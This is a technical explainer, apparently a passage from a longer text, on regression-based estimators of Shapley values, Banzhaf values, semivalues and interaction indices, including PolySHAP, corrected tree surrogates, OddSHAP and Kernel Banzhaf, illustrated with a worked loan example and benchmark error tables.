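A more flexible function often gives better estimates than a linear one if there are enough evaluations. KernelSHAP fits an additive function to the evaluated coalitions, then returns that function's Shapley values, which are its coefficients. The fitted function is a surrogate for v, a simpler function whose Shapley values are easy to compute. A program can follow the same two steps with a more flexible surrogate, such as one that includes products of features or a set of decision trees. In most tests with enough evaluations, these surrogates reduced the squared error by amounts ranging from 10% to a factor of more than a thousand. With too few evaluations they can do worse than KernelSHAP, and tree surrogates can converge to the wrong values unless the program corrects them.

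### Adding products of features

PolySHAP, which Fumagalli, Witter and Musco proposed in 2026, adds interaction terms to KernelSHAP's regression. A term for A and B is 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise, so its coefficient gives the pair extra points. The regression still uses the Shapley kernel and the efficiency constraint. With one such term, the best fit to all six coalitions in the loan game is:

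| Term | A | B | C | A with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 10.5 | 4.5 | 1 | 3 |

The second step shares each interaction coefficient equally among its members, just as the Shapley value splits a dividend. If c_T is the coefficient of a group T, then

φ_i = c_i + Σ c_T / |T|

where the sum runs over the interaction terms that include i. A gets 10.5 + 1.5 = 12, B gets 4.5 + 1.5 = 6 and C gets 1, which are the true values. The extra term reduces the sum of squared errors from 15 to 6, but it cannot improve the attributions here, because KernelSHAP is already exact when it uses every coalition.

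The extra term can make a difference when the program uses a sample. Suppose it evaluates only A, B, C and AB, with equal weights, in the original loan game and in the version without the three-way effect:

| Game | True values | Additive surrogate | With an A–B term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the three-way effect | (13, 7, 2) | (12.4, 6.4, 3.2) | (13, 7, 2) |
| Original | (12, 6, 1) | (11.8, 5.8, 1.4) | (12.25, 6.25, 0.5) |

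In the first game, A and B are the only features that interact, so the richer surrogate matches v exactly. In the original game, the richer surrogate has no term for the three-way effect, and its squared error is 0.375, compared with 0.24 for the additive surrogate. More terms help only if they capture enough of v to make up for having more coefficients to estimate.

### Why the estimates still converge to the right values

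Suppose a straight line is drawn on a table and a point lies above the table. Finding the spot on the line nearest to the point gives the same result as first dropping the point straight down onto the table and then finding the spot on the line nearest to where it lands.

The same rule applies to games, with the kernel-weighted sum of squared differences as the squared distance. The point is v, the line is the set of additive functions with the required total, and the table is the larger set that also allows interaction terms. The additive function nearest to v is therefore also the one nearest to the richer surrogate fitted to v. By the regression theorem, its coefficients are the Shapley values of both v and the surrogate, even though the two assign different values to some coalitions.

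The loan game shows how the differences cancel. The surrogate's errors are −0.5 for A, −0.5 for B, 1 for C, 2 for AB, 0.5 for AC and 0.5 for BC. The errors for coalitions that contain A sum to 2, as do those for B and those for C. The errors affect a feature's Shapley value only if its total differs from the other features' totals. Here the totals are equal, so the errors don't change the Shapley values.

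This argument works for any choice of interaction terms, as long as the surrogate also includes a term for each individual feature and the regression uses the kernel weights and the constraint. PolySHAP is therefore consistent even if it leaves out most of the interactions in v.

### What PolySHAP gained on 15 games

Fumagalli, Witter and Musco tested PolySHAP on 15 games, with 30 predictions for each. Ten games came from random forests trained on tabular data. The other five came from neural networks, four for images and one for the sentiment of film reviews.

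Without paired sampling, adding higher-order terms usually reduced the error. On Estate, a dataset of house prices with 15 features, the mean squared error was 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ for KernelSHAP, 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ with terms for all pairs of features, and 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ with terms for all triples as well.

With complementary pairs, the second-order surrogate gives the same estimates as KernelSHAP, so the gain begins at order three. These are some of the mean squared errors with pairing:

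| Game | Features | Explained model | KernelSHAP | Third-order PolySHAP | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 8 | Random forest | 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 140 times |
| Adult | 14 | Random forest | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 63 times |
| Estate | 15 | Random forest | 5.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 1,900 times |
| ViT9 | 9 | Image network | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.2 times |
| DistilBERT | 14 | Text network | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 times |

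The gains are very large for the forests and small for the neural networks, probably because neural networks have more high-order interactions. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues estimated the strength of interactions by order and found almost no interaction above order five in tree-based models, but substantial interaction in an image network and a text network.

The number of terms limits how far PolySHAP can go. A full surrogate has this many coefficients:

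| Features | Order 1 | Up to order 2 | Up to order 3 | Up to order 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 55 | 175 | 385 |
| 20 | 20 | 210 | 1,350 | 6,195 |
| 79 | 79 | 3,160 | 82,239 | 1,584,740 |

The least-squares fit needs more evaluations than coefficients, preferably many more. On NHANES, a health dataset with 79 features, a second-order fit with 3,174 unpaired evaluations had almost as many coefficients as data points. Its mean squared error was 0.24, compared with 0.012 for KernelSHAP. Including only half of the pairwise terms reduced the error to 0.005.

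Higher-order fits also take longer to compute. With d′ coefficients and m evaluations, the computation grows as m·d′² + d′³. A third-order fit with 20 features has 67.5 times as many coefficients as KernelSHAP, so the first term is more than 4,500 times as large for the same m. This hardly matters when each model call is slow. For an image network, model calls took up most of the running time, and the choice of surrogate made almost no difference to it. For fast random forests with many features, the third- and fourth-order fits were noticeably slower.

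Leaving out some of the third-order terms saves evaluations and time, but loses much of the gain in accuracy. On Estate with pairing, including half of the third-order terms reduced the error about fivefold, compared with 1,900-fold for including all of them. With 60 or more features, PolySHAP could include only a small share of the third-order terms, and the improvement was modest. A better method would first find out which interactions matter, then fit coefficients only for those.

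### Trees as surrogates

Decision trees can find interactions without being given a list of interaction terms. Each split in a surrogate tree separates the coalitions that contain a particular feature from those that do not, and splits further down can depend on the result of earlier ones. Gradient boosting adds up many such trees, fitting each one to the errors left by the previous trees. TreeSHAP then computes the exact Shapley values of the summed trees.

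The nested-projection argument does not apply to tree surrogates. Boosted trees with one split each sum to an additive function plus a constant. The best such fit to all eight coalitions of the loan game, weighted equally, gives A 12.25 points, B 6.25 and C 1.25, which sum to 19.75 instead of 19. More evaluations cannot correct this error, because the fit already uses every coalition.

Kernel weights and the constraint would fix this example but not the general problem, because boosting chooses its splits greedily and often stops before reaching the best fit. Deeper trees could match the loan game exactly, but with dozens of features a practical set of trees will not match v on every coalition. The remaining errors can have nonzero Shapley values, which the estimate leaves out.

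### Correcting the surrogate's error

Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, estimate what the surrogate leaves out and add it back. Let g be the surrogate. By linearity,

φ_i(v) = φ_i(g) + φ_i(v − g)

The program computes the first term exactly and estimates the second from the sampled coalitions. If P(S) is the probability of drawing S, the estimate is

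φ̃_i = φ_i(g) + (1/m) · Σ [ v(S) − g(S) ] · k_i(S) / P(S)

Here k_i(S) is the coefficient of v(S) in the Shapley formula for feature i. The method is called RegressionMSR, for "maximum sample reuse", because every evaluation contributes to every feature's estimate.

In the loan game, the errors of the one-split trees have a Shapley value of −0.25 for each feature. Adding this correction gives (12, 6, 1).

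The correction uses the same kind of weighted sum as unbiased KernelSHAP, but with v − g in place of v, so a more accurate surrogate g leaves less sampling error.

Fitting the surrogate and computing the correction on the same coalitions biases the estimate. Boosted trees fit their training data closely, so their errors are smaller on those coalitions than on unseen ones, and the correction comes out too small. The estimate is still consistent, but it stays too close to the surrogate's own Shapley values.

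To avoid this, Witter and colleagues use cross-fitting. They divide the sampled coalitions into ten parts, train a surrogate on nine of them and calculate the correction on the tenth. They repeat this for each part and average the ten results, which makes the estimate unbiased. Cross-fitting was more accurate than using the same coalitions for both steps in 90 of 112 comparisons, which used trees and covered Shapley values and related measures. The simpler method typically had 1.8 times the error but ran 2.6 to 9.9 times faster, so it is an option when model calls are so fast that fitting takes most of the time.

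If the program fits an additive surrogate with the Shapley regression and then corrects it on the same coalitions, the correction is exactly zero because the regression has already balanced the errors, so the method is identical to Leverage SHAP. Cross-fitting makes the method unbiased, and its average error over eight datasets was only 17% higher than that of Leverage SHAP. Removing the bias increased the error much more for unbiased KernelSHAP in the 2021 experiments.

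### How well corrected trees did

Witter and colleagues compared their tree version with Leverage SHAP, using 40 evaluations per feature and a single baseline row. The explained model was a neural network for the four smaller datasets and a random forest for the others. These are the mean relative squared errors:

| Dataset | Explained model | Leverage SHAP | Corrected trees | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
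| Adult | Neural network | 5.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 31 times |
| Forest Fires | Neural network | 7.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.7 times |
| Real Estate | Neural network | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ | None |
| Bike Sharing | Neural network | 1.9 × 10⁻³ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.1 times |
| Breast Cancer | Random forest | 9.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.1 times |
| Independent | Random forest | 7.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 times |
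| NHANES | Random forest | 9.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 280 times |
| Communities | Random forest | 6.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.5 times |

The average error over all eight datasets was 3.4 times lower with trees. On Real Estate, Leverage SHAP was already almost exact, so a better surrogate could reduce the error only slightly. The advantage of trees generally grew with the budget, because trees keep improving with more data after an additive surrogate has reached the limit of what it can describe.

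With few evaluations, however, corrected trees do worse than KernelSHAP. They have a guarantee for larger budgets, but like the one for Leverage SHAP, it depends on a misfit that the user cannot calculate.

The correction helps even when the surrogate is good. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues ran a separate test of the same boosted trees with and without it, using roughly 100 evaluations per feature. On eight games, leaving it out multiplied the mean squared error by between 1.4 and 12.

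### Keeping only the strongest interactions

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, also fit boosted trees, but their main aim is to find out which features interact. They developed the method for language models, where the features can be several hundred words and each model call is expensive. It has four steps:

1. Draw random coalitions, all with equal probability, and replace the missing words with a mask.
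2. Fit boosted trees to the model's outputs.
3. Rewrite the trees as a weighted sum of products, the Fourier representation, and keep only the largest coefficients.
4. Refit those coefficients to the data if this improves predictions in cross-validation.

About 200 coefficients were enough to match the full set of trees on a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. A short formula then gives any standard attribution, including the Shapley values.

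The method relies on interactions being hierarchical, meaning that if three features interact strongly, pairs of them usually do too. Butler and colleagues checked this on 20 inputs from the two tasks. When they removed one feature at a time from the strongest interactions, the smaller group was also among the strongest more than 80% of the time. Trees suit this pattern because an early split on one feature can already improve the fit.

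Boosted trees are less well suited to an interaction between features that have no effect individually or in smaller groups. Suppose a game with three features, A, B and C, is worth 1 when an odd number of them is present and 0 otherwise. Coalitions with A average 0.5, and so do coalitions without A. The same holds for B and C, so no first split improves the fit. A tree that splits only when the fit improves would never split, and would give every feature a value of 0 instead of 1/3. In simulations, boosted trees performed worse on functions with a few strong interactions that were not hierarchical.

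ProxySPEX predicted the outputs of masked inputs about 15% to 25% better than a lasso, and needed about a tenth as many model calls as SPEX, an earlier method for finding interactions. These tests measure how well the surrogate predicts the model's output, not the accuracy of its Shapley values. Without a correction, its Shapley value estimates are neither consistent nor unbiased. Witter and colleagues report that ProxySPEX is more accurate than KernelSHAP with up to five evaluations per feature, but less accurate with more. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco describe the two as comparable at the larger budgets.

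### Regressing on odd terms alone

OddSHAP, from Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, uses trees to choose interaction terms and a regression to estimate them. It fits only the odd part of v, since the Shapley values depend only on that part.

PolySHAP's terms do not allow this separation. The product that is 1 when A and B are both present is neither odd nor even. Every product in the Fourier representation is one or the other, so a program can keep those with an odd number of features and leave out the rest. For the loan game, let a, b and c be −1 when the feature is present and 1 when it is missing. The odd part of v is then

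−6.125a − 3.125b − 0.625c + 0.375abc

If β_T is the coefficient of the product for a group T, the Shapley values are

φ_i = −2 · Σ β_T / |T|

where the sum runs over the groups of odd size that contain i. For A this is −2 · (−6.125 + 0.375/3) = 12. The same formula gives 6 for B and 1 for C.

The algorithm works as follows:

1. Sample coalitions in complementary pairs and evaluate them.
2. Fit boosted trees to the results.
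3. If there are fewer than ten evaluations per feature, return the trees' own Shapley values and stop.
4. Otherwise, extract the odd products of three or more features with the largest coefficients in the trees. Choose enough of them to give the regression about one coefficient for every ten evaluations.
5. Discard the trees' coefficients and estimate new ones by a regression with the kernel weights and the efficiency constraint, using half the difference between v(S) and v(Sᶜ) for each pair.
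6. Convert the new coefficients into Shapley values.

With 79 features and 5,000 evaluations, the regression has 500 coefficients. Of these, 79 are for single features and 421 are for interactions, but there are 79,079 possible triples and many more products of five or more features.

OddSHAP remains consistent when it uses trees to choose terms, because the final regression still includes every individual feature. If the trees miss an important interaction, the surrogate is less accurate and the variance is higher, but the estimate still approaches the right values as the number of coalitions grows. Below ten evaluations per feature, OddSHAP returns uncorrected tree estimates, so this safeguard doesn't apply.

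With 10,000 evaluations, fitting about 1,000 coefficients reduced the mean squared error at least sixfold compared with Leverage SHAP, and 62-fold on breast cancer data. With one coefficient for every two evaluations, the regression overfitted and lost some of these gains. Choosing good terms also requires deep enough trees. Limiting the trees to fewer than five levels made the estimates less accurate, while allowing more than the default of ten helped little.

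The main drawback is fitting time. The number of coefficients grows with the evaluation budget, so doubling the budget makes the regression take eight times as much computation. Above 10,000 evaluations, the regression accounted for almost all of the running time not spent on model calls. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues recommend limiting the number of interactions when the budget is large.

### When the explained model is also made of trees

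Tree surrogates have an advantage when the explained model is a tree ensemble. If a fixed baseline supplies the missing values, the model follows the actual input's branch at each split where the feature is present and the baseline's branch where it is missing. The value function is therefore a sum of trees that split on which features are present, and the surrogate has the same form.

Many of the tests use such models, and Fumagalli, Witter and Musco acknowledge that this favours RegressionMSR in their comparison. Even so, with pairing, RegressionMSR had 11 to 32 times the error of third-order PolySHAP on the forests for Housing, Adult and Estate, which have few enough features for PolySHAP to include every triple. On a forest trained on synthetic data with 60 features in correlated groups, RegressionMSR had almost six times the error of plain KernelSHAP.

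The neural networks are a fairer test of tree surrogates. Paired KernelSHAP's error was 2.8 times RegressionMSR's on the ViT9 image network and 2.4 times on the DistilBERT text network. RegressionMSR also had lower error than third-order PolySHAP on both. Together with the improvements on three of the four neural networks in the earlier table, these results suggest that corrected trees also help with models other than trees. However, all six networks have at most about 15 features, because testing the estimates required evaluating every coalition. The size of the gain in accuracy is still unknown for neural networks with dozens or hundreds of features.

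## Can the same regression estimate Banzhaf values, semivalues and interactions?

The regression can estimate all three, though not equally well. With different weights on the coalitions, it returns other averages of the marginal contributions, and with products of features it returns interactions. The version for Banzhaf values is as simple as KernelSHAP and did very well in tests. Exact regressions exist for all other semivalues, but most estimators derived from them compute averages instead of fitting a function. For the best-known index of Shapley interactions, the regression is proven correct for pairs of features but only conjectured to be correct for larger groups.

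### What the weights change

If the regression keeps its efficiency constraint but can use any weights that depend only on coalition size, it produces a family of attributions that includes the Shapley value. Ruiz, Valenciano and Zarzuelo (1998) studied this family in *The Family of Least Square Values for Transferable Utility Games*.

With three features, the regression gives (11, 5, 3) for the loan game if all the weight is on single features and (13, 7, −1) if it is all on pairs. Any other weights give a mixture of these two answers, and the Shapley values (12, 6, 1) lie exactly halfway between them.

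Every member of the family satisfies efficiency, symmetry and linearity. Only the Shapley value satisfies these three and the null-player axiom, so every other member violates that axiom. For example, the loan game could have a fourth feature, D, that never changes the score. With four features, equal weights are no longer the Shapley kernel, and the constrained regression with equal weights gives D about −0.19 points rather than zero. The constraint forces the attributions to a total that these weights would not otherwise produce, and D receives a quarter of the adjustment.

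### Equal weights and the Banzhaf value

Without the constraint, equal weights lead to the Banzhaf value. It is the plain average of a feature's marginal contributions over all coalitions of the other features:

Banzhaf value of i = (1/2^(d−1)) · Σ [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The Banzhaf value comes from the study of voting, where it is the probability that a voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one by joining it, when the coalition is picked at random from all those without that voter. In the loan game, A contributes 10, 16, 10 and 13 points to the four coalitions it can join, so its Banzhaf value is the average, 12.25. B gets 6.25 and C gets 1.25. The three values sum to 19.75 instead of the total of 19, because the definition doesn't require them to add up to the total.

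The Shapley value gives each of the t members of a group 1/t of the group's dividend, and the Banzhaf value gives each 1/2^(t−1). These shares are equal for single features and pairs, so the values differ only if three or more features interact. In the loan game, the three-way effect of −3 adds −1 to each feature's Shapley value and −0.75 to its Banzhaf value. The Banzhaf share shrinks much faster as groups get larger. If ten features produce 100 points only when all are present, each has a Shapley value of 10 but a Banzhaf value of about 0.2.

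The Banzhaf value also depends mostly on medium-sized coalitions, because there are more of them. With 20 features, coalitions containing 7 to 12 of the other 19 account for 83% of its weight, compared with 30% for the Shapley value.

Hammer and Holzman, in *Approximations of Pseudo-Boolean Functions; Applications to Game Theory* (1992), proved the link between Banzhaf values and regression. They fit a linear function with a free constant term to all 2^d coalitions, including the empty and full ones, with equal weights. At the best fit, the errors average to zero over the coalitions that contain i and over those that don't, so the fitted function has the same two averages as v. Since the other features are equally common in both groups, the difference between the averages is i's coefficient. For A, the averages are 15.25 and 3, so its coefficient is 12.25.

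The fitted function for the loan game is −0.75 + 12.25A + 6.25B + 1.25C, where each letter is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. If the function is forced to be zero at the empty coalition, the coefficients drop to (11.875, 5.875, 0.875). Removing the efficiency constraint from KernelSHAP is therefore not enough to get Banzhaf values, because the constant must be fitted too.

### Kernel Banzhaf

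Liu, Witter and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Banzhaf*, turned this regression into a sampling algorithm. They code a present feature as ½ and a missing one as −½. Each column then averages zero over all coalitions, so the constant no longer affects the coefficients and the regression can omit it. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Draw m/2 coalitions, each of the 2^d having the same probability, and add their complements.
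2. Evaluate v for all m coalitions.
3. Fit an ordinary least-squares regression without weights or constraints. Its coefficients are the estimates.

Hammer and Holzman prove their theorem for any real-valued function. Only their corollary about voting power is limited to games with values of 0 and 1 in which adding a player never lowers the value. Liu, Witter and colleagues incorrectly describe the whole result as limited to such games. Their new contribution is the estimator and its analysis.

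As in KernelSHAP, pairing cancels any constant and all pairwise interactions. If no interaction involves more than two features, the algorithm returns the exact Banzhaf values once the pairs determine all d coefficients.

All rows have the same leverage score, d/2^d, so drawing coalitions uniformly is leverage sampling. This gives the same kind of guarantee as for Leverage SHAP, with a number of evaluations of the same order. The bound on the relative squared error is again εγ, where γ is now the squared misfit divided by the sum of squares that the linear function explains.

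On datasets small enough to check, the median γ was around 100, which makes the bound nearly useless in practice, although Liu, Witter and colleagues call this value small. The medians for the Shapley regression were all below 1. Much of the difference probably comes from the average level of v, which counts as misfit because the regression has no constant term. In the loan game, shifting v to average zero would reduce γ from 1.78 to 0.035. Since pairs cancel any constant, the algorithm should do far better than its guarantee.

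The tests, which used tree models on eight datasets with 20 evaluations per feature and 50 runs, support this. The table gives the median relative squared error for six of the datasets. "Monte Carlo" averages separate marginal contributions for each feature. "Sample reuse" (MSR) takes the average value of the sampled coalitions that contain a feature and subtracts the average value of those that don't.

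| Dataset | Features | Monte Carlo | Sample reuse | Kernel Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 8 | 0.0173 | 0.0368 | 0.0006 |
| Adult | 14 | 0.0116 | 0.0482 | 0.0006 |
| German Credit | 20 | 0.0158 | 0.0511 | 0.0009 |
| NHANES | 79 | 0.0019 | 0.0496 | below 0.00005 |
| Communities | 101 | 0.0123 | 0.0547 | 0.0008 |
| TUANDROMD | 241 | 0.0155 | 0.0553 | 0.0012 |

The errors in the sample-reuse column are all close to 0.05 because, in a random sample, the coalitions with feature i contain slightly more or fewer of the other features than those without it. The method attributes the effect of this imbalance to i. In an additive game, this alone produces a relative squared error of about (d − 1)/m, which is close to 0.05 at this budget. A regression accounts for the other features, so it avoids this error. KernelSHAP has the same advantage over its unbiased version.

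Results were similar for neural networks on the smaller datasets. Kernel Banzhaf also ranked the most important features more accurately, especially on the larger datasets.

### Do Banzhaf values tolerate noise better?

Coalition values are often noisy, for example when each v(S) is an average over a few random background rows. Liu, Witter and colleagues, citing Wang and Jia (2023) among others, note that Banzhaf values tend to be more robust than Shapley values.

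One reason is that the Banzhaf value weights all coalitions equally. If every v(S) has independent noise with variance σ², and a program evaluates all the coalitions, the noise in an attribution depends on the sum of the squared weights, which is smallest when the weights are equal. With ten features, a Banzhaf value has a noise variance of 0.004σ² and a Shapley value 0.046σ², about 12 times as much. Most of the difference comes from the large weights that the Shapley value gives to the empty and full coalitions and those one feature away from them.

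The advantage is much smaller when the program samples coalitions. With m draws and independent noise, the noise variance per feature is 4σ²/m in the regression for Banzhaf values, compared with about 5.1σ²/m for KernelSHAP with ten features and about 10.3σ²/m with 100. Noise is therefore a weak reason to prefer Banzhaf values for sampled estimates when the model has few features.

Robustness also depends on the estimator. When Liu, Witter and colleagues added random noise to every evaluation, Kernel Banzhaf was the most accurate method at low noise levels. At high levels, Kernel Banzhaf, its unpaired version and sample reuse were about equally accurate. The Monte Carlo method was the least accurate at every noise level, probably because each marginal contribution contains the noise of two evaluations.

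### Semivalues

Shapley and Banzhaf values are both semivalues, weighted averages of marginal contributions whose weights depend only on coalition size. Many semivalues are the average marginal contribution of feature i when a number w between 0 and 1 is chosen at random and each other feature is then included independently with probability w. If w is drawn uniformly, this average is the Shapley value, and if w is always ½, it is the Banzhaf value. Fixing w at another number gives a weighted Banzhaf value.

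Beta Shapley values draw w from a beta distribution with two parameters, α and β. A larger α favours small coalitions and a larger β favours large ones. These are four semivalues of the loan game:

| Semivalue | Weight for joining ∅ | Each single feature | The other pair | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 12 | 6 | 1 | 19 |
| Banzhaf | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 12.25 | 6.25 | 1.25 | 19.75 |
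| Beta Shapley (2, 1) | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 11.5 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 18.5 |
| Beta Shapley (1, 2) | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 12.5 | 6.5 | 0.5 | 19.5 |

Much of the interest in these alternatives comes from data valuation, where the players are training examples and v(S) is the accuracy of a model trained on the examples in S. Li and Yu (2024) write in *One Sample Fits All* that the best semivalue varies from task to task, so practitioners may want to try several.

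Probabilistic values are a wider class whose weights may also depend on which feature joins and which features are already present. Li and Yu, however, use the term for averages with size-based weights, and reserve "semi-value" for those that come from a random w.

### A regression for every semivalue

The difference between the values of two features, i and j, depends only on coalitions that contain exactly one of them. If a coalition S contains i but not j, the worth of S enters i's value with the weight for joining the rest of S, and enters j's value with minus the weight for joining S. Subtracting j's value from i's therefore gives the worth of S a coefficient equal to the sum of the two weights.

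Li and Yu (2024), in *Faster Approximation of Probabilistic and Distributional Values via Least Squares*, use this sum as the regression weight. They prove that the unconstrained regression then returns the semivalue plus the same constant for every feature. For Beta Shapley (2, 1), a single feature gets a weight of 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 and a pair gets 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3. The regression returns (11.33, 5.33, 1.33), with each coefficient 1/6 too low. The ranking is already correct, which is enough if the goal is only to discard the least valuable training examples.

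Efficiency determines the missing constant for Shapley values, but the total of other semivalues isn't known in advance. Li and Yu solve this by adding a null feature, which never changes v and so must have a value of zero. If its coefficient is −0.2, every coefficient is 0.2 too low. In the enlarged game, replacing the null feature with i in a coalition changes the coalition's value by i's marginal contribution. The correct regression weight for a coalition is therefore the semivalue's weight for joining a coalition with one fewer feature.

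Their estimator, GELS, uses sample averages instead of fitting this regression. It draws coalitions with probability proportional to the regression weights and, for each feature, averages v over the draws that contain it. It then subtracts the null feature's average from each of these averages and multiplies the result by a known constant. Any error in the null feature's average shifts all the estimates equally, so it cannot change their ranking.

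If v is bounded, GELS needs on the order of d log d evaluations to reach a fixed accuracy for Banzhaf values and for Beta Shapley values with both parameters above 1. When either parameter equals 1, the bound is larger by a factor of up to (log d)². The earlier general-purpose method needed d² log d.

Liu, Witter and colleagues give another exact regression for semivalues, but its guarantee weakens as the weights become less equal. By their formula, the bound for a ten-feature game is about 320 times weaker for the Shapley value than for the Banzhaf value with the same ε and γ. They found in initial experiments that this dependence on the weights can limit accuracy, and left the question open.

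### One sample for many values

A program can estimate several semivalues from the same sample of coalitions. Li and Yu's second method, One-Sample-Fits-All, stores two averages of v for each feature and coalition size s: one over the sampled coalitions of size s that contain the feature, and one over those of size s − 1 that do not. The estimate of any semivalue is a weighted sum, over s, of the differences between these two averages.

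For A in the loan game, the differences are 10 − 0 = 10 at size 1, 16 − 3 = 13 at size 2 and 19 − 6 = 13 at size 3. Weights of (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) give the Shapley value of 12, and weights of (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) give the Banzhaf value of 12.25. Beta Shapley (2, 1) uses (1/2, 1/3, 1/6) and gives 11.5. Changing the semivalue requires no further model calls.

The method evaluates all coalitions of sizes 0, 1, d − 1 and d, and samples the other sizes with probability proportional to 1/√(s(d − s)). Others proposed the same compromise between kernel and leverage sampling for Shapley values. Li and Yu prove that on the order of d log d evaluations are enough for all Beta Shapley values with parameters of at least 1, including the Shapley value. For weighted Banzhaf values, the bound rises to d^1.5 log d because estimating them requires a larger share of the draws at particular coalition sizes. Tuning the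 sampling to one chosen semivalue lowers the bound to d log d.

Like GELS, this method works with averages. It therefore still has sampling error in an additive game, which KernelSHAP and Kernel Banzhaf recover exactly.

### Training a network on the regression

A regression can also serve as a training objective. In *FW-Shapley*, Panda, Tandon and Balasubramanian (2025) train a neural network to output Beta Shapley values, which they call weighted Shapley values, in a single pass. Training reduces the regression's squared error over many inputs and random coalitions, and doesn't require the correct values.

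Their regression weight is the Shapley kernel multiplied by the semivalue's total weight at size s, which is only approximately right. The proof treats the total weights of neighbouring sizes as equal, which requires many more features than the larger of α and β. Li and Yu's exact weight is equivalent to the Shapley kernel times a mixture of two total weights, one for a feature whose joining makes a coalition of size s and one for a feature joining a coalition that already has size s. For Beta Shapley (2, 1) in the loan game, a single feature should count twice as much as a pair, but the approximate formula makes it count 1.5 times as much. The regression then puts A 10.4 points above C instead of 10. The loan game has only three features, far fewer than the proof requires. The error should be much smaller in the intended applications, which have about a thousand features or tens of thousands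 of training examples.

Panda and colleagues also prove that the network's average error is bounded by a constant times the square root of its excess loss, provided the values have a fixed sum. In tests on image classifiers, they measured how well a model classified an image when given only the pixels ranked most important. By this measure, FW-Shapley beat FastSHAP, a similar network for ordinary Shapley values, by 27% on average. In finding mislabelled training images, it matched a fast method based on nearest neighbours and was 14 times faster, including half an hour of training. Neither test measures how close the outputs are to the true weighted Shapley values, which would have taken too much computation to calculate.

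### Choosing the sample and the surrogate together

For Shapley values, an estimator's error depends on how well the surrogate it subtracts from v approximates v. Liu, Lee and colleagues prove that the same holds for many weighted averages and regressions that estimate other semivalues. Sample reuse, for example, in effect subtracts only group averages. They also show that their error formula is accurate even when m grows only slightly faster than d, so it applies at realistic budgets.

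The error then depends on the surrogate and the sampling probabilities. EASE, a method by Liu, Lee and colleagues, uses the data to choose both. It fits a surrogate to a pilot sample, estimates which kinds of coalition the surrogate fits badly, and uses those estimates to set the probabilities for drawing new coalitions. It then chooses a final surrogate to minimise the estimated error, with cross-fitting to avoid bias. They report that EASE had a lower mean squared error than existing estimators for a range of semivalues at the same number of evaluations.

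### Measuring the interaction itself

So far, interactions have only affected the values of single features. The interaction effect of a pair is how much two features add together beyond what they add separately. For A and B in the loan game, this effect is 20 − 10 − 4 = 6 points when C is missing and 19 − 12 − 6 + 2 = 3 points when C is present.

The Shapley interaction index (SII) averages such effects over all coalitions T of the other features, with weights t!(d − 2 − t)!/(d − 1)! for pairs. In the loan game both cases count equally, so the index is 4.5 for A and B, and −1.5 for each of the other pairs. The index for a pair equals the Shapley value the two features would have if merged into one, minus the Shapley value of each in the game without the other. For A and B, this is 18.5 − 10 − 4 = 4.5.

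*KernelSHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) applies such an index to a house in San Francisco, for which a model predicts a price of $454,000. According to the Shapley values, latitude and longitude both raise the predicted price. When the explanation includes pairs, latitude alone no longer has a positive effect, but the combination of latitude and longitude does. This makes sense because neither coordinate identifies the city without the other.

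### Two regressions for Shapley interactions

With equal weights, the regression extends easily to interactions. Hammer and Holzman proved that the best polynomial of order k has the same average interaction effects as v at every order up to k. If the program codes features as ½ and −½, the coefficients are Banzhaf interactions. The products of features are then uncorrelated over all coalitions, so adding third-order terms leaves the second-order coefficients unchanged.

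The Shapley kernel doesn't have this property. With this kernel, each coefficient of a polynomial depends on which other terms the polynomial includes, and for a long time nobody knew a regression that returned the SII. Tsai and colleagues responded in 2023 by defining a different index, Faith-SHAP. Its interactions are the coefficients of a single polynomial with all terms up to order k, fitted with the Shapley kernel and required to match the values of the empty and full coalitions exactly. When PolySHAP includes all these terms, it fits the same polynomial but then converts the coefficients into Shapley values.

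KernelSHAP-IQ keeps the SII and builds the approximation in stages. It starts from the additive function that assigns each feature its Shapley value. When a coalition contains only one feature of a pair, this function still adds half of the pair's interaction to the coalition's value, although the interaction needs both features. The second stage therefore subtracts half of the SII for every pair that the coalition splits. For A alone, the approximation changes from 12 to 12 − ½(4.5 − 1.5) = 10.5, closer to the true 10. Over the six coalitions, the sum of squared errors falls from 15 to 1.5.

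In the loan game, Faith-SHAP of order two gives exactly the same function. The two methods first differ when four features interact. Suppose a game is worth 30 points if all four of its features are present and 0 otherwise:

| Method (order two) | Points per feature | Points per pair | Squared error with Shapley kernel weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faith-SHAP | −6 | 9 | 123.75 |
| SII | −7.5 | 10 | 131.25 |

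Both functions total 30 points and imply the correct Shapley value of 7.5 for each feature. Faith-SHAP has the smaller error under the Shapley kernel by construction. The SII solves a different weighted regression, and it fits the coalitions of three features better and those of one or two features worse.

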